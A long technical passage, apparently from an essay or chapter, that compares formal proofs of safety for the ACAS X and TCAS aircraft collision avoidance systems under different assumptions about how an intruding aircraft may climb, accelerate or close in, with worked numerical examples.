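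Many of the counterexamples did not worry the developers, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, whereas the test assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which checks whether an advisory is "safeable", meaning that it is already safe or that a later advisory can still correct it. This test produced far fewer counterexamples.

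Neither test verifies the whole table, and Jeannin and colleagues call the exercise a thorough test rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell even though it is not best at any corner. The comparison also ignores the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight.

They also suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X. Engineers could penalise unsafe advisories heavily when computing the table, or add the penalty in flight. Alternatively, a separate monitor could replace any advisory that fails the test. The monitor would give the strongest guarantee, but only while the intruder flew straight.

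### Why a failure against a straight intruder still counts

An intruder that is free to turn, climb and descend can also fly straight, so every NMAC that is possible in the straight-line model is also possible in a model with a freer intruder. If "Do Not Climb" can cause an NMAC with an intruder that holds its course, it cannot be safe against every intruder. A proof of safety in the straight-line model does not carry over to a freer intruder, which can follow paths that the proof does not cover.

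Only the NMAC carries over to a freer intruder, but a counterexample also requires a safe alternative advisory. In the "Do Not Climb" example, an advisory to maintain the climb would have been safe against the straight-flying intruder. But if the intruder levelled off immediately, as a descending airliner might well do, the climbing ownship would be within 20 feet of the intruder's altitude when the two came within 500 feet horizontally. Both the table's advisory and this alternative are therefore unsafe against a freer intruder.

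An advisory can also fail the test without leading to an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues describe two aircraft exactly 500 feet apart horizontally and flying away from each other, with the intruder well above. A climb advisory fails the test there, although the ownship would need infinite acceleration to cause an NMAC. Before applying a counterexample to freer intruders, one must therefore find an actual path that ends in an NMAC, as in the "Do Not Climb" case.

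That path makes "Do Not Climb" unsafe in a hybrid system proof, where every permitted response must work. But the advisory also permits a descent, and a pilot who descended at 500 ft/min would pass nearly 120 feet below the straight-flying intruder. The advisory would therefore count as safe against this particular intruder in a hybrid game, where one good response is enough.

### Altitude envelopes and conflict intervals

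Kouskoulas and colleagues wanted to cover intruders that accelerate. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) requires the aircraft to be too close horizontally and vertically at the same moment, so they analysed the horizontal motion first and used it to determine when altitude matters.

A horizontal conflict interval is a period in which the aircraft might be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. In one example, both aircraft fly in circles that cross at two places, and the intervals run from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds. Outside these intervals, the aircraft can safely be at the same altitude. The vertical part of the proof depends only on when each interval starts and ends, so it works for any horizontal motion as long as those times are correct.

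For the vertical part, the analyst chooses a sequence of manoeuvres for each aircraft in advance. Each manoeuvre has a duration, a permitted range of vertical speeds and limits on acceleration, and the pilot may accelerate in any way within those limits. The altitude envelope is the band of altitudes the aircraft could have reached at each moment. Its upper edge is the path of an aircraft that always accelerates upward as hard as the limits allow, and its lower edge is the path of one that always accelerates downward as hard as they allow. Within each manoeuvre, each edge is a parabola followed by a straight line, like the nominal trajectory. The intruder's envelope can start with some thickness to allow for errors in the intruder's measured altitude.

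The encounter is safe if, throughout each conflict interval, one aircraft's lower edge is more than 100 feet above the other's upper edge. The edges are made of parabolas and lines, so the test only has to check whether some quadratic expressions stay positive between two times. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the test correct in Coq, a general-purpose proof checker.

For the two airliners, the conflict interval runs from 24.3 to 25.5 seconds after the advisory. If the intruder's plan is to climb at up to 1,000 ft/min for ten seconds and then level off, with accelerations of up to g/4, the upper edge of its envelope rises to 167 feet and stays there. An ownship that waits five seconds and then climbs at 1,500 ft/min or more is at least 443 feet up when the interval begins, so the envelopes are at least 276 feet apart. But if the intruder keeps climbing at 1,000 ft/min after the ten seconds,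 the gap can shrink to 56 feet, which is an NMAC. The theorem does not cover this case, because the intruder has left its plan.

An analyst who does not know the intruder's plan can choose a very broad manoeuvre instead, but the envelope then grows quickly. With accelerations of up to g/4 and no limit on vertical speed, the intruder could be 2,500 feet higher or lower after 25 seconds, and the ownship's 460-foot climb would not take it clear of the envelope.

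### Testing coordinated advisories

Kouskoulas and colleagues used the new method to examine encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X and both pilots follow its advice. The intruder's plan then comes from ACAS X itself, so they queried a prototype for the advisories it would give each aircraft and used those as the two sequences of manoeuvres. They assumed that each pilot responds five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one.

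An earlier run on straight-line encounters had taken nearly a month to set up and complete, and it found so many unsafe cases that the team had trouble sorting them. Since they already knew the system was not safe everywhere, they studied where it was dangerous and why instead of trying to check the whole table.

Kouskoulas and colleagues examined 589,560 states and found 29,295 safeable counterexamples, in which the advisories from ACAS X did not guarantee separation but a different set would have. They then ran these states through full simulations of ACAS X, in which neither aircraft accelerated except to follow advice. In 3,301 of the counterexamples, about one in nine, ACAS X gave advice that led to an NMAC. The others may still be unsafe, because a simulation follows only one path, while the envelope test covers all the permitted ones.

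All 3,301 had closure rates between 10 and 200 feet per second, or roughly 6 to 118 knots. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 800 feet per second are within 500 feet of each other for little more than a second. At 100 feet per second they are that close for 10 seconds, and at 10 feet per second for 100 seconds. They must stay 100 feet apart vertically that whole time. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the designers had made faulty assumptions about how long aircraft can stay close together, and reported that the developers were addressing the problem in the final system.

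In one of these NMACs, the two aircraft flew along nearly parallel tracks. The ownship was descending at 2,500 ft/min and the intruder, above it, at 8,500 ft/min. ACAS X advised the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical speed. The intruder then passed through the ownship's altitude while the two aircraft were still close horizontally, and the NMAC occurred twelve seconds into the encounter. At one point they were only 15.5 feet apart vertically.

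The method can handle turns, but this test used straight horizontal paths, so the closure rate stayed constant during each encounter. The intruder manoeuvred only vertically and only as ACAS X advised. The 3,301 failures therefore occurred under favourable conditions, with both pilots following their advisories. The states that passed might still fail if the intruder turned or ignored its advisory.

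### Cooperation as an assumption

*On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms*, a much earlier analysis by Lygeros and Lynch, assumes even more cooperation. Both aircraft are assumed to carry TCAS, both pilots to comply with it, and neither aircraft to accelerate horizontally. Lygeros and Lynch also assume that, after a finite number of changes, TCAS settles on opposite advisories, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

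Their proof follows a single quantity, the vertical separation that TCAS's advice should produce by the time the aircraft are closest horizontally. In simplified form it is

*S* = *d* + *w*τ,

where *d* is the height of the climbing aircraft above the descending one, *w* is the slowest rate at which two complying pilots could increase it, and τ is the time left until the closest point. Each second, the term *w*τ shrinks by *w*, but *d* grows by at least *w*, so *S* never falls. At the closest point τ is zero and *S* equals the actual separation. If *S* starts above the separation TCAS requires, the aircraft will therefore have at least that much when they are closest. The full version allows for the pilots' delay and for rounding in the measured vertical speeds.

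Avoiding a collision is much easier when the intruder cooperates. If one airliner in the earlier example follows an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min and the other follows one to descend at the same rate, they pass about 920 feet apart vertically, twice as far as when the intruder stays level.

The theorem guarantees separation only at the closest horizontal point, which does not rule out an NMAC. Suppose the required vertical separation is 400 feet, the aircraft close head-on at 50 feet per second, and the one told to climb starts below the other. With opposite 1,500 ft/min advisories, their vertical speeds differ by 50 feet per second. Eight seconds before the closest point, they could be at the same altitude and 400 feet apart horizontally, and still have 400 feet of vertical separation at the closest point. In a fast encounter, they would still be thousands of feet apart eight seconds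 before the closest point, but the slow encounters in which ACAS X failed show that the distinction matters.

Lygeros and Lynch acknowledge that they have not yet proved that TCAS settles on opposite advisories. Jeannin and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the proof is by hand. A longer version of Lygeros and Lynch's paper, written with Carl Livadas, makes further simplifications. Karlsson's seminar slides, *High-Level Modelling and Analysis of TCAS* (2001), list exact sensors and infinite vertical acceleration among its assumptions. One seminar participant asked why the work had not begun with realistic assumptions instead of leaving them to future research.

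In 1997, Lygeros and Lynch argued that much of the complexity of TCAS addresses human factors, and that it is better to prove the essential part first and restore the complications gradually. In *Formal Verification of the TCAS Algorithms*, Lygeros, Livadas and Lynch add that engineers kept changing TCAS, and that even a small change could mean repeating many simulations, whereas a proof might need only a small repair.

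A proof that assumes the intruder will cooperate does not cover an intruder that does nothing. A conflict resolution framework described by Tech Briefs has a separate requirement for each case. A manoeuvre must work when only the ownship makes it, and also when both aircraft manoeuvre. If it meets only the second requirement, it may fail when the other pilot does not respond.

It is reasonable to assume that an intruding airliner has the necessary equipment. Kuchar and Drumm report in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that more than 25,000 aircraft have TCAS and that it is mandatory on all large transport aircraft. Assuming that both pilots comply is riskier. Over Überlingen, TCAS issued opposite advisories, as Lygeros and Lynch assume, but only one crew followed them.

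## Limits on the intruder's climb and descent

The proofs described so far restrict the intruder to a straight line, a plan known in advance, or full cooperation. Cleaveland and colleagues drop all three restrictions in Model 2, one of seven models in their paper. The intruder may climb and descend freely, subject only to a limit on its vertical acceleration. The two aircraft still approach each other horizontally at a constant closure rate.

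### The rules of Model 2

As before, *r* is the horizontal distance, *k* is the closure rate and *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship. The vertical speed *v* is now relative: it is the ownship's climb rate minus the intruder's. If *a*_o is the ownship's vertical acceleration and *a*_i is the intruder's, the aircraft move according to

*r*′ = −*k*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*_o − *a*_i.

The intruder can choose any acceleration between −*c* and *c*, and the ownship can choose any between −*a*_max and *a*_max, where *a*_max is its maximum acceleration. The intruder can change its acceleration at any time, but the ownship must keep the one it chose until ACAS X issues a new advisory or renews the current one.

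The ownship cannot respond to the intruder's acceleration because ACAS X tracks only positions and speeds. A real system could estimate the acceleration from successive speeds, but only after a delay. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS, for example, interrogates nearby transponders once every five seconds or once a second, depending on the threat. An intruder accelerating at g/4 changes its vertical speed by nearly 500 ft/min in one second.

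Because *v* is relative, the climb rate in an advisory is relative too. Suppose the intruder is level when ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min. In the model, the ownship's target is then to climb 1,500 ft/min faster than the intruder. If the intruder starts to climb at 1,000 ft/min, the ownship has to reach 2,500 ft/min to meet the target. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the system converts the relative target into a climb rate for the pilot only once, when it issues the advisory. A pilot who holds the displayed 1,500 ft/min has therefore obeyed the advisory but is no longer following the strategy that the proof relies on.

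### The acceleration the ownship needs

The formulas for the straight-line safe region use a minimum acceleration *a* for the ownship, which Cleaveland and colleagues call *a*_lo. With an intruder that manoeuvres, the relative acceleration *a*_o − *a*_i has to meet this minimum instead. For a climb advisory, the worst intruder also climbs, with *a*_i as close to *c* as it can get. The ownship can make up for this by choosing

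*a*_o ≥ *a*_lo + *c*,

since *a*_o − *a*_i is then greater than *a*_lo + *c* − *c*, which is *a*_lo. It can only do so if its own limit is high enough, so the theorem assumes that

*a*_max ≥ *a*_lo + *c*.

Under this assumption, the straight-line safe region needs no changes, because its formula contains only relative heights and speeds. From any state in the region, the nominal trajectory passes clear of the intruder. An ownship with a relative acceleration above *a*_lo stays on or above that path and climbs at least as fast as the path does. A new nominal trajectory drawn from any later point in the ownship's flight therefore lies on or above the old one and also passes clear, so the intruder cannot force the ownship out of the region.

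Cleaveland and colleagues illustrate this with two encounters. The intruder climbs with acceleration *c* in one and flies straight in the other. The aircraft's altitudes are quite different in the two encounters, but the vertical separation grows in exactly the same way.

### The winning strategy

The ownship's strategy for a climb advisory has two phases:

*a*_o = *a*_lo + *c* while the relative climb rate is below the target

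*a*_o = *c* once it has reached the target.

In the second phase the relative acceleration is *c* − *a*_i, which is always positive, so the relative climb rate cannot fall back below the target. For a descent, the ownship accelerates downwards by the same amounts.

The strategy does not depend on what the intruder does, but the first phase is shorter if the intruder's motion happens to help. Suppose both aircraft start level, *a*_lo and *c* are both g/4, and the target is 1,500 ft/min. The ownship then accelerates upwards at g/2.

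| Intruder | Time to reach the target | Ownship's climb rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs with acceleration g/4 | 3.1 s | 3,000 ft/min |
| Stays level | 1.6 s | 1,500 ft/min |
| Descends with acceleration g/4 | 1.0 s | 1,000 ft/min |

The second phase is less practical. The ownship can't tell whether the intruder is accelerating, so it has to keep accelerating upwards at *c* in case it is. If the intruder in fact stays level, the ownship will be climbing at more than 6,300 ft/min ten seconds after it reaches the target. The first phase may also last longer than necessary, because the intruder's side of the game decides when ACAS X renews the advisory. No sensible pilot would fly like this, but the strategy is meant to show that an escape exists. In a later model, Cleaveland and colleagues give the ownship a warning when its relative climb rate is about to leave the advised range,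 so it can stop accelerating until the warning comes.

The proof for the manoeuvring intruder is not much harder than the one for an intruder that flies straight. It takes 196 steps in KeYmaera X instead of 163, and the program checks it in 35 seconds instead of 18. Much of this simplicity comes from using relative speed instead of a separate variable for each aircraft's climb rate, but without those variables the model cannot limit either aircraft's climb rate.

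### An intruder that can accelerate harder

If the intruder can accelerate harder than the ownship, no strategy works from some starting positions, even with a large vertical gap. Suppose the two airliners are 25 seconds from meeting, both level, and the ownship is 1,000 feet higher. The ownship can accelerate at up to g/2 and the intruder at up to 5g/8. For the first three seconds, the intruder matches the ownship's acceleration, which keeps the gap at 1,000 feet. It then keeps its upward acceleration g/8 greater than the ownship's. After another 21.3 seconds, the gap has shrunk by about 910 feet, and the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically just as they come within 500 feet horizontally.

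However often the ownship climbs, descends or reverses, the result is the same, because the intruder can match each maneuver with an extra g/8 of acceleration. Only a shorter encounter would help the ownship. In ten seconds, the extra g/8 gains the intruder about 200 feet, so an ownship that started 1,000 feet higher would be in no danger.

When the two aircraft can accelerate equally hard, the intruder can keep a gap from opening but cannot close one. The ownship needs more acceleration than the intruder to be sure of gaining height, and *a*_lo measures how much more.

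### How large *c* can be

Cleaveland and colleagues don't give *a*_max a numerical value. Jeannin and colleagues take g/2 as the usual limit. With that value and the standard g/4 response to a first advisory, *c* can be at most g/4, or about 8 ft/s². An intruder accelerating at this limit takes 3.1 seconds to go from level flight to a climb of 1,500 ft/min.

For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the expected response from the ownship's pilot is g/3, which leaves only g/6 for the intruder. At g/6, the intruder would need 4.7 seconds to reach 1,500 ft/min. Raising *a*_lo to g/3 lowers the limit on the intruder, but it also enlarges the safe region, adding positions from which a g/4 response would not be enough. To cover an intruder at g/5 after a strengthened advisory, we can set *a*_lo = g/4 in the theorem and accept the smaller region.

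The same exchange is possible in general. The theorem requires only that *a*_lo be positive, so *c* can be anything below *a*_max, but the safe region shrinks as *c* grows. The table shows this effect when *a*_max is g/2. It assumes that both aircraft start level at the same altitude and close at 800 ft/s, and that the ownship responds immediately to an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min.

| *c* | Largest possible *a*_lo | Time to be sure of a 100 ft gap | Minimum distance at the advisory |
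|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | g/2 | 4.8 s | 4,300 ft |
| g/4 | g/4 | 5.6 s | 4,950 ft |
| 3g/8 | g/8 | 7.1 s | 6,200 ft |
| 7g/16 | g/16 | 10.0 s | 8,500 ft |

The minimum distance in the second row is the same as when the ownship accelerates at g/4 away from an intruder that flies straight. The intruder in the second row manoeuvres, so the ownship keeps that distance only by accelerating twice as hard.

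These limits apply to advisories that must be safe no matter how long the pilot follows them. The proof for advisories that ACAS X may correct later needs a stricter inequality.

### The standard response is not enough

If *a*_lo and *c* are both g/4 and *a*_max is g/2, the ownship's pilot has to use the aircraft's full permitted acceleration. If *c* is g/8 instead, any acceleration from 3g/8 to g/2 would be sufficient.

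The standard response of g/4 is not enough in either case. Suppose the pilot responds at once to a climb advisory by accelerating upwards at g/4, and the intruder, starting level at the same altitude, does the same. The relative acceleration is zero, so the aircraft never separate, and the encounter ends in an NMAC even though the pilot responded as ACAS X assumes. An intruder accelerating at only g/8 would still halve the relative acceleration, so the ownship would need 7.1 seconds instead of 5.6 to gain 100 feet of separation.

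The theorem is consistent with this because it states only that the ownship has a winning strategy, and accelerating at g/4 isn't one. For a pilot who never exceeds g/4, *a*_max is effectively g/4, and the inequality then allows the intruder no acceleration unless *a*_lo is reduced. An analyst could set both *a*_lo and *c* to g/8 to obtain a theorem that covers this pilot, but advisories would have to come earlier. In the proof by Jeannin and colleagues, where the intruder flies straight, the standard response of g/4 is always enough.

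### No limit on vertical speed

Model 2 limits how quickly each aircraft can change its vertical speed but not the vertical speed itself. An intruder that accelerates upwards at g/4 for 20 seconds reaches about 9,650 ft/min. By then, an ownship that follows the winning strategy must be climbing at 11,150 ft/min to stay 1,500 ft/min faster than the intruder. The strongest ACAS X advisory requires a climb of only 2,500 ft/min.

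Other work on collision avoidance does limit vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues consider speeds of up to 5,000 ft/min typical for both aircraft. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) uses a range of ±3,200 ft/min in its case study of VerticalCAS, a vertical collision avoidance system. The intruder in that study stays level, but if both aircraft manoeuvre, their maximum vertical closing speed is, according to the paper, the sum of their maximum rates, which would be 6,400 ft/min. The next table shows how such limits would change the encounter for an intruder that starts level and accelerates at g/4 until it reaches its maximum rate.

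| Intruder's maximum climb rate | Height it gains in 20 s | Climb rate the ownship needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,609 ft | 11,150 ft/min |
| 5,000 ft/min | 1,235 ft | 6,500 ft/min |
| 3,200 ft/min | 890 ft | 4,700 ft/min |

The guarantee still holds without a limit on the intruder's speed. The theorem covers impossibly fast intruders as well as possible ones, so it is stronger than it needs to be. Leaving out the ownship's limit is more serious, because the winning strategy may require a climb that the aircraft cannot perform.

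Suppose the ownship can accelerate at g/2 but can't climb faster than 2,500 ft/min. It starts level with the intruder, which accelerates upwards at g/4. The ownship reaches its maximum rate after 2.6 seconds. The intruder reaches the same rate after 5.2 seconds, when the gap is 54 feet. The intruder can then hold that gap by matching the ownship's climb, or close it by climbing faster, so an ownship that keeps climbing will never get 100 feet clear. Yet *a*_max, *a*_lo and *c* satisfy the inequality, and at a closure rate of 800 feet per second the safe region includes every starting distance above about 4,950 feet.

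With speed limits, then, having more acceleration than the intruder is no longer enough. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a two-dimensional chase in *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader*. The pursuer has limited speed and acceleration, while the evader has limited speed but can change direction instantly. They show that the pursuer can always catch the evader if the pursuer has the higher maximum speed. Their chase has no time limit, whereas two aircraft that meet head-on are close together for only a second or two, so an agile ownship may still get away from a faster intruder. But it would need a different strategy from the one in Model 2, such as reversing at the right moment.

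Kouskoulas and colleagues avoid the problem because their plans include a range of vertical speeds for each manoeuvre. They prove that an aircraft outside the range accelerates towards it and that an aircraft inside the range stays there. Model 2 needs no plan, but to include such limits it would need a separate climb rate for each aircraft.

### No pilot delay

Model 2 also leaves out the pilot's reaction time, so the ownship's new acceleration takes effect as soon as the advisory appears. Cleaveland and colleagues list the standard delays of five and three seconds in their table of advisories, but none of their seven models uses them.

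A delay matters more when the intruder manoeuvres, because the intruder can use the time. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the ownship stays level for five seconds while the intruder accelerates upwards at g/4. By the time the pilot responds, the intruder is 100 feet higher and climbing at about 2,400 ft/min. The ownship now accelerates at g/2, but it takes another five seconds to match the intruder's climb rate and is by then 200 feet below it. If the ownship then follows the nominal trajectory, it needs a further 13.6 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder.

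The whole manoeuvre takes 23.6 seconds, so at a closure rate of 800 feet per second the advisory must come when the aircraft are at least 19,400 feet apart. Without the delay, 4,950 feet would be enough. With the delay and an intruder that stays level, 8,950 feet would be enough. In practice, ACAS X could reverse the advisory to a descent, which would be much easier once the intruder is above the ownship. But the theorem covers a reversal only if the aircraft are in the safe region for the new advisory when ACAS X issues it.

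Jeannin and colleagues allow for a delay by starting the nominal trajectory from the worst position and speed the ownship could reach before its pilot responds. The same method should work for Model 2 if the calculation also includes the worst the intruder could do in that time. If the ownship accelerates downwards at g/2 for five seconds while the intruder accelerates upwards at g/4, the ownship ends up about 300 feet below the intruder, and the gap is growing at more than 7,200 ft/min. Few encounters would leave room to recover from that, so an analyst would probably want a tighter limit on what the ownship does during the delay.

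### Choosing a value for *c*

Cleaveland and colleagues argue that every aircraft has a physical limit on its vertical acceleration, and that the ownship can reasonably be expected to know this limit from the intruder's type. Transponders transmit an aircraft's identity, but Katz and colleagues point out that small aircraft such as gliders and ultralights may not carry them. A collision avoidance system then has to detect these aircraft by radar or camera, and may not be able to tell their type. Even when the system knows the type, it can't infer from it how the pilot is likely to fly, and the physical limit may be far higher than any vertical acceleration in normal flight.

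Setting *c* too low is dangerous because the ownship will respond too gently. Suppose the ownship assumes that *c* is g/8 and accelerates upwards at 3g/8, but the intruder accelerates upwards at g/4. The aircraft start level at the same altitude, 5,500 feet apart, and close at 800 feet per second. These starting conditions are inside the safe region for an *a*_lo of g/4, but when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, the vertical gap is only 79 feet. If the ownship had assumed a *c* of g/4 and accelerated at g/2 until it reached the target, the gap would have been at least 117 feet.

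A pilot could avoid this mistake by always accelerating as hard as the aircraft allows, which requires no knowledge of the intruder. The value of *c* would still affect which advisories are safe and how early they must be issued. But the pilot would have to maneuver violently in every encounter, even though the intruder flies straight in the great majority of them.

When *c* is too high, the theorem remains true but is less useful, because a system that relied on the smaller safe region would have to alert pilots earlier and more often. If *a*_max is g/2 and *c* is g/2 or more, no positive *a*_lo satisfies the inequality, so the theorem does not apply. A single value of *c* for all intruders would have to suit the most agile aircraft the ownship might meet, which could well be more agile than an airliner.

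The ownship might instead estimate the limit during the encounter. In their fifth model, Cleaveland and colleagues let the ownship choose an estimate and revise it if the intruder accelerates harder than that. They suggest that the two aircraft might also agree on a limit, or that the ownship might announce one for the intruder to respect. Their proof sets the estimate to *c* itself, the most cautious option, so it does not show how well a less cautious estimate would work.

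Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, tested a related idea in simulation. They used trial and error to train a program to fly the ownship, and added a shield, a second program that overrides any action it cannot establish is safe. Some intruders followed ACAS X advice to avoid a collision, and the shield had to treat the others as adversaries. By observing the intruder, the ownship could try to work out which kind it had met, and manoeuvre less drastically if the intruder was following the advice.

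An ownship that could make this inference earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with 4.5 for one that had to treat every intruder as an adversary, and neither crashed. An ownship with no shield earned 6.7 but crashed about 25 times during testing. The inference therefore recovered nearly all the reward lost to worst-case caution, but it made the guarantee probabilistic, because noisy observations can make an adversary look compliant. Feng and colleagues allowed a total error probability of one in ten million per encounter.

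## Limits on how fast the intruder closes in

The intruder in Model 2 can climb and descend freely, but it can't turn towards the ownship or speed up, because either would change the closure rate. In Model 3 of Cleaveland and colleagues, the intruder instead controls how fast the two aircraft approach each other, but its vertical speed is constant.

### The rules of Model 3

With the same symbols as before, the aircraft move according to

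*r*′ = −*k*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*_o.

The intruder can set *k* to any value from 0 to a constant *v*_max. It can change *k* at any time and by any amount, while the ownship keeps the acceleration it chose when the last advisory arrived. For example, an intruder could close at 1,600 feet per second, hold its distance for half a minute, and then close at 1,600 feet per second again. Cleaveland and colleagues interpret these changes as the intruder flying faster or turning.

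Cleaveland and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that *k* cannot be negative, so the intruder cannot reverse the closure. It therefore cannot turn round to chase the ownship, or climb or descend with it in a helix.

The ownship wins by following the nominal trajectory, as it would against an intruder that flies straight. (This requires *a*_max to be at least *a*_lo, a condition that appears in Model 1 but not in the published text of Model 3.) The standard g/4 response is therefore enough, and the climb rate on the pilot's display stays correct because the intruder's vertical speed doesn't change. Model 3 requires more distance instead of the extra ownship acceleration required in Model 2.

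### Why constant closure rates are enough

The safe region for Model 3 considers only intruders that pick one closure rate and keep it. For a climb advisory, it consists of the states in which, for every time *t* from zero onwards and every *k* from 0 to *v*_max,

|*r* − *kt*| > 500 or *h* < *z*(*t*) − 100,

where *z*(*t*) is the height the ownship gains relative to the intruder on the nominal trajectory. An intruder that keeps changing its closure rate might seem to need a more complicated test.

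Letting the intruder vary its closure rate doesn't make more NMACs possible than a constant rate would, because whether there is an NMAC at time *t* depends only on where the aircraft are at that moment. Suppose the intruder closes at 1,600 feet per second for five seconds and then holds its distance for another five. After ten seconds it has closed 8,000 feet, the same as if it had closed at a steady 800 feet per second. Any pattern of closure rates has an average between 0 and *v*_max, and a steady approach at that average puts the intruder in the same place at time *t*. In both cases, the distance closed by time *t* can be anything from 0 to *v*_max·*t*.

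The ownship's height at time *t* is also the same in both cases, since its climb doesn't depend on *k*. If a varying approach led to an NMAC, some steady approach would lead to one at the same moment, so the test would already have rejected the advisory.

### The earliest possible arrival

The condition has a simpler reading for aircraft that are still more than 500 feet apart. The intruder cannot come within 500 feet horizontally before

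*t*₁ = (*r* − 500)/*v*_max,

so until then altitude doesn't matter. At any later time *t*, the intruder could have closed at a steady (*r* − 500)/*t*, which is within its limits and puts it exactly 500 feet away. The ownship therefore has to be clear at every one of those times, which means that the safe region is simply

*h* < *z*(*t*) − 100 for every *t* ≥ *t*₁.

The ownship must be vertically clear by the intruder's earliest possible arrival, *t*₁, and must stay clear from then on. If the ownship is already gaining height on the intruder and continues to do so, checking the gap at *t*₁ is enough. An ownship that is still sinking relative to the intruder when the advisory comes must also be clear at its lowest point relative to the intruder, if it reaches that point after *t*₁.

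A system that used this condition would need to know *v*_max but not the intruder's current closure rate, so an error in measuring that rate could not make an unsafe advisory look safe.

Although Model 3 is written as a game, the argument also shows that every permitted response to this intruder is safe, not only the winning strategy, because every compliant pilot stays on or above the nominal trajectory.

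### What the limit costs in distance

In the earlier climb example, the ownship needed about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet clear of a level intruder. At a constant closure rate of 800 feet per second, the advisory therefore had to come when the aircraft were at least 4,950 feet apart.

A *v*_max of 1,600 feet per second, or about 950 knots, is slightly more than the closure rate of two jets that meet head-on at 450 knots each. With this limit, the ownship still needs 5.6 seconds, but the intruder might cover 8,900 feet in that time. The advisory must therefore come when the aircraft are at least 9,400 feet apart, even if the intruder never closes faster than 800 feet per second. Model 3 leaves out pilot delay. If the ownship stayed level for five seconds before the pilot responded, the distance would be about 17,400 feet.

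The more slowly the aircraft actually approach each other, the more unnecessary distance this caution adds. The next table lists the time that remains when the aircraft are 9,400 feet apart and the distance that would be enough if the closure rate stayed constant.

| Actual closure rate | Minimum distance if it stays constant | Time from 9,400 ft until the aircraft are 500 ft apart |
|---|---|---|
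| 1,600 ft/s (950 knots) | 9,400 ft | 5.6 s |
| 800 ft/s (474 knots) | 4,950 ft | 11 s |
| 200 ft/s (118 knots) | 1,600 ft | 44 s |
| 34 ft/s (20 knots) | 690 ft | 4 min 20 s |

In the last row, the ownship is overtaking an aircraft that flies 20 knots slower. A system that always kept the ownship inside the Model 3 safe region would issue a climb advisory more than four minutes before the two aircraft could meet. Few pilots would tolerate such advisories for long, because they would nearly always prove unnecessary.

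### An encounter that is safe only because it is short

A greater distance solves the problem only if the vertical gap is growing. Suppose the ownship is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min and has an advisory to climb at least that fast. The intruder is 300 feet below and 8,500 feet away, climbing at 2,100 ft/min, so the vertical gap shrinks by 10 feet every second.

If the aircraft close at a constant 800 feet per second, they come within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds and are more than 500 feet apart again by 11.3 seconds. The vertical gap is still more than 185 feet at that point, so the advisory is safe under the straight-line proof. But if the intruder slows the closing speed to 400 feet per second, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 20 seconds, when the vertical gap has shrunk to 100 feet, and an NMAC occurs.

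The advisory fails the Model 3 test from any distance because the nominal trajectory never becomes permanently clear of the intruder. A stronger advisory would pass if it had the ownship's pilot immediately start to accelerate at g/3 towards a climb of 2,500 ft/min. The gap would shrink by about 5 feet and then grow, so the ownship would be safe however long the intruder stayed nearby.

The same reasoning rules out the mildest advisories. One of them tells the pilot not to descend faster than 500 ft/min. A pilot who obeys it may still descend at 500 ft/min and eventually reach the altitude of a level intruder below, however large the initial gap. If the closure rate is constant, the two aircraft may pass each other long before then. With Model 3's intruder, the test rejects all six advisories of this type whenever the intruder is level and the aircraft have not yet passed. Model 3 does not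 account for the stronger advisory that ACAS X may issue later.

### The two ends of the range

Without an upper limit on *k*, the earliest arrival time *t*₁ would be zero from any distance. An intruder 50 nautical miles away could reach the ownship before it began to climb. The safe region would then contain only states in which the ownship was already more than 100 feet clear and would stay clear, and no warning distance could help an ownship that started at the intruder's altitude.

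A lower limit on closing speed above zero would force the intruder to leave eventually, and some short encounters would return to the safe region. In the example with the shrinking gap, the aircraft must close 9,000 feet and be past each other within 20 seconds, so the lower limit would have to be above 450 feet per second, or about 267 knots.

Such a limit would exclude every aircraft that approaches slowly on a nearly parallel course, and these are the encounters in which Kouskoulas and colleagues found that ACAS X failed. Jeannin and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which two descending aircraft closed at only 90 feet per second and stayed within 500 feet of each other horizontally for seven seconds. The theorem would not have covered that encounter with a lower limit of even 100 feet per second. A lower limit of zero is therefore sensible, although it makes the safe region much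 smaller.

### Who controls the closure rate

Cleaveland and colleagues give the intruder "sole control" over the closure rate. In reality it depends on both aircraft. If **s** is the intruder's horizontal position relative to the ownship and **v** is its relative velocity, the same vectors that Scott and colleagues use in their well-clear monitor, then the closure rate is

*k* = −(**s** · **v**)/|**s**|.

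The relative velocity **v** is the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's, so the ownship can change *k* as well. This means *v*_max depends on both aircraft and must be at least the sum of their highest ground speeds.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses intruder speeds between 845 and 868 feet per second (500 to 514 knots) in its case study of a neural network that advises turns. If the ownship and intruder both flew at 868 feet per second, the closure rate could range from zero on parallel courses to 1,736 feet per second head-on.

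A *v*_max of 1,600 feet per second would be too low for that pair. If the ownship used it and started the climb from the earlier example when the intruder was 9,400 feet away, an intruder closing at 1,736 feet per second would come within 500 feet about half a second too early, when the vertical gap was only 89 feet. A lower limit is sometimes enough when the ownship's speed is known. If the ownship flies at 250 knots and the intruder cannot exceed 450, *v*_max can be about 1,180 feet per second, which reduces the warning distance from 9,400 feet to about 7,100.

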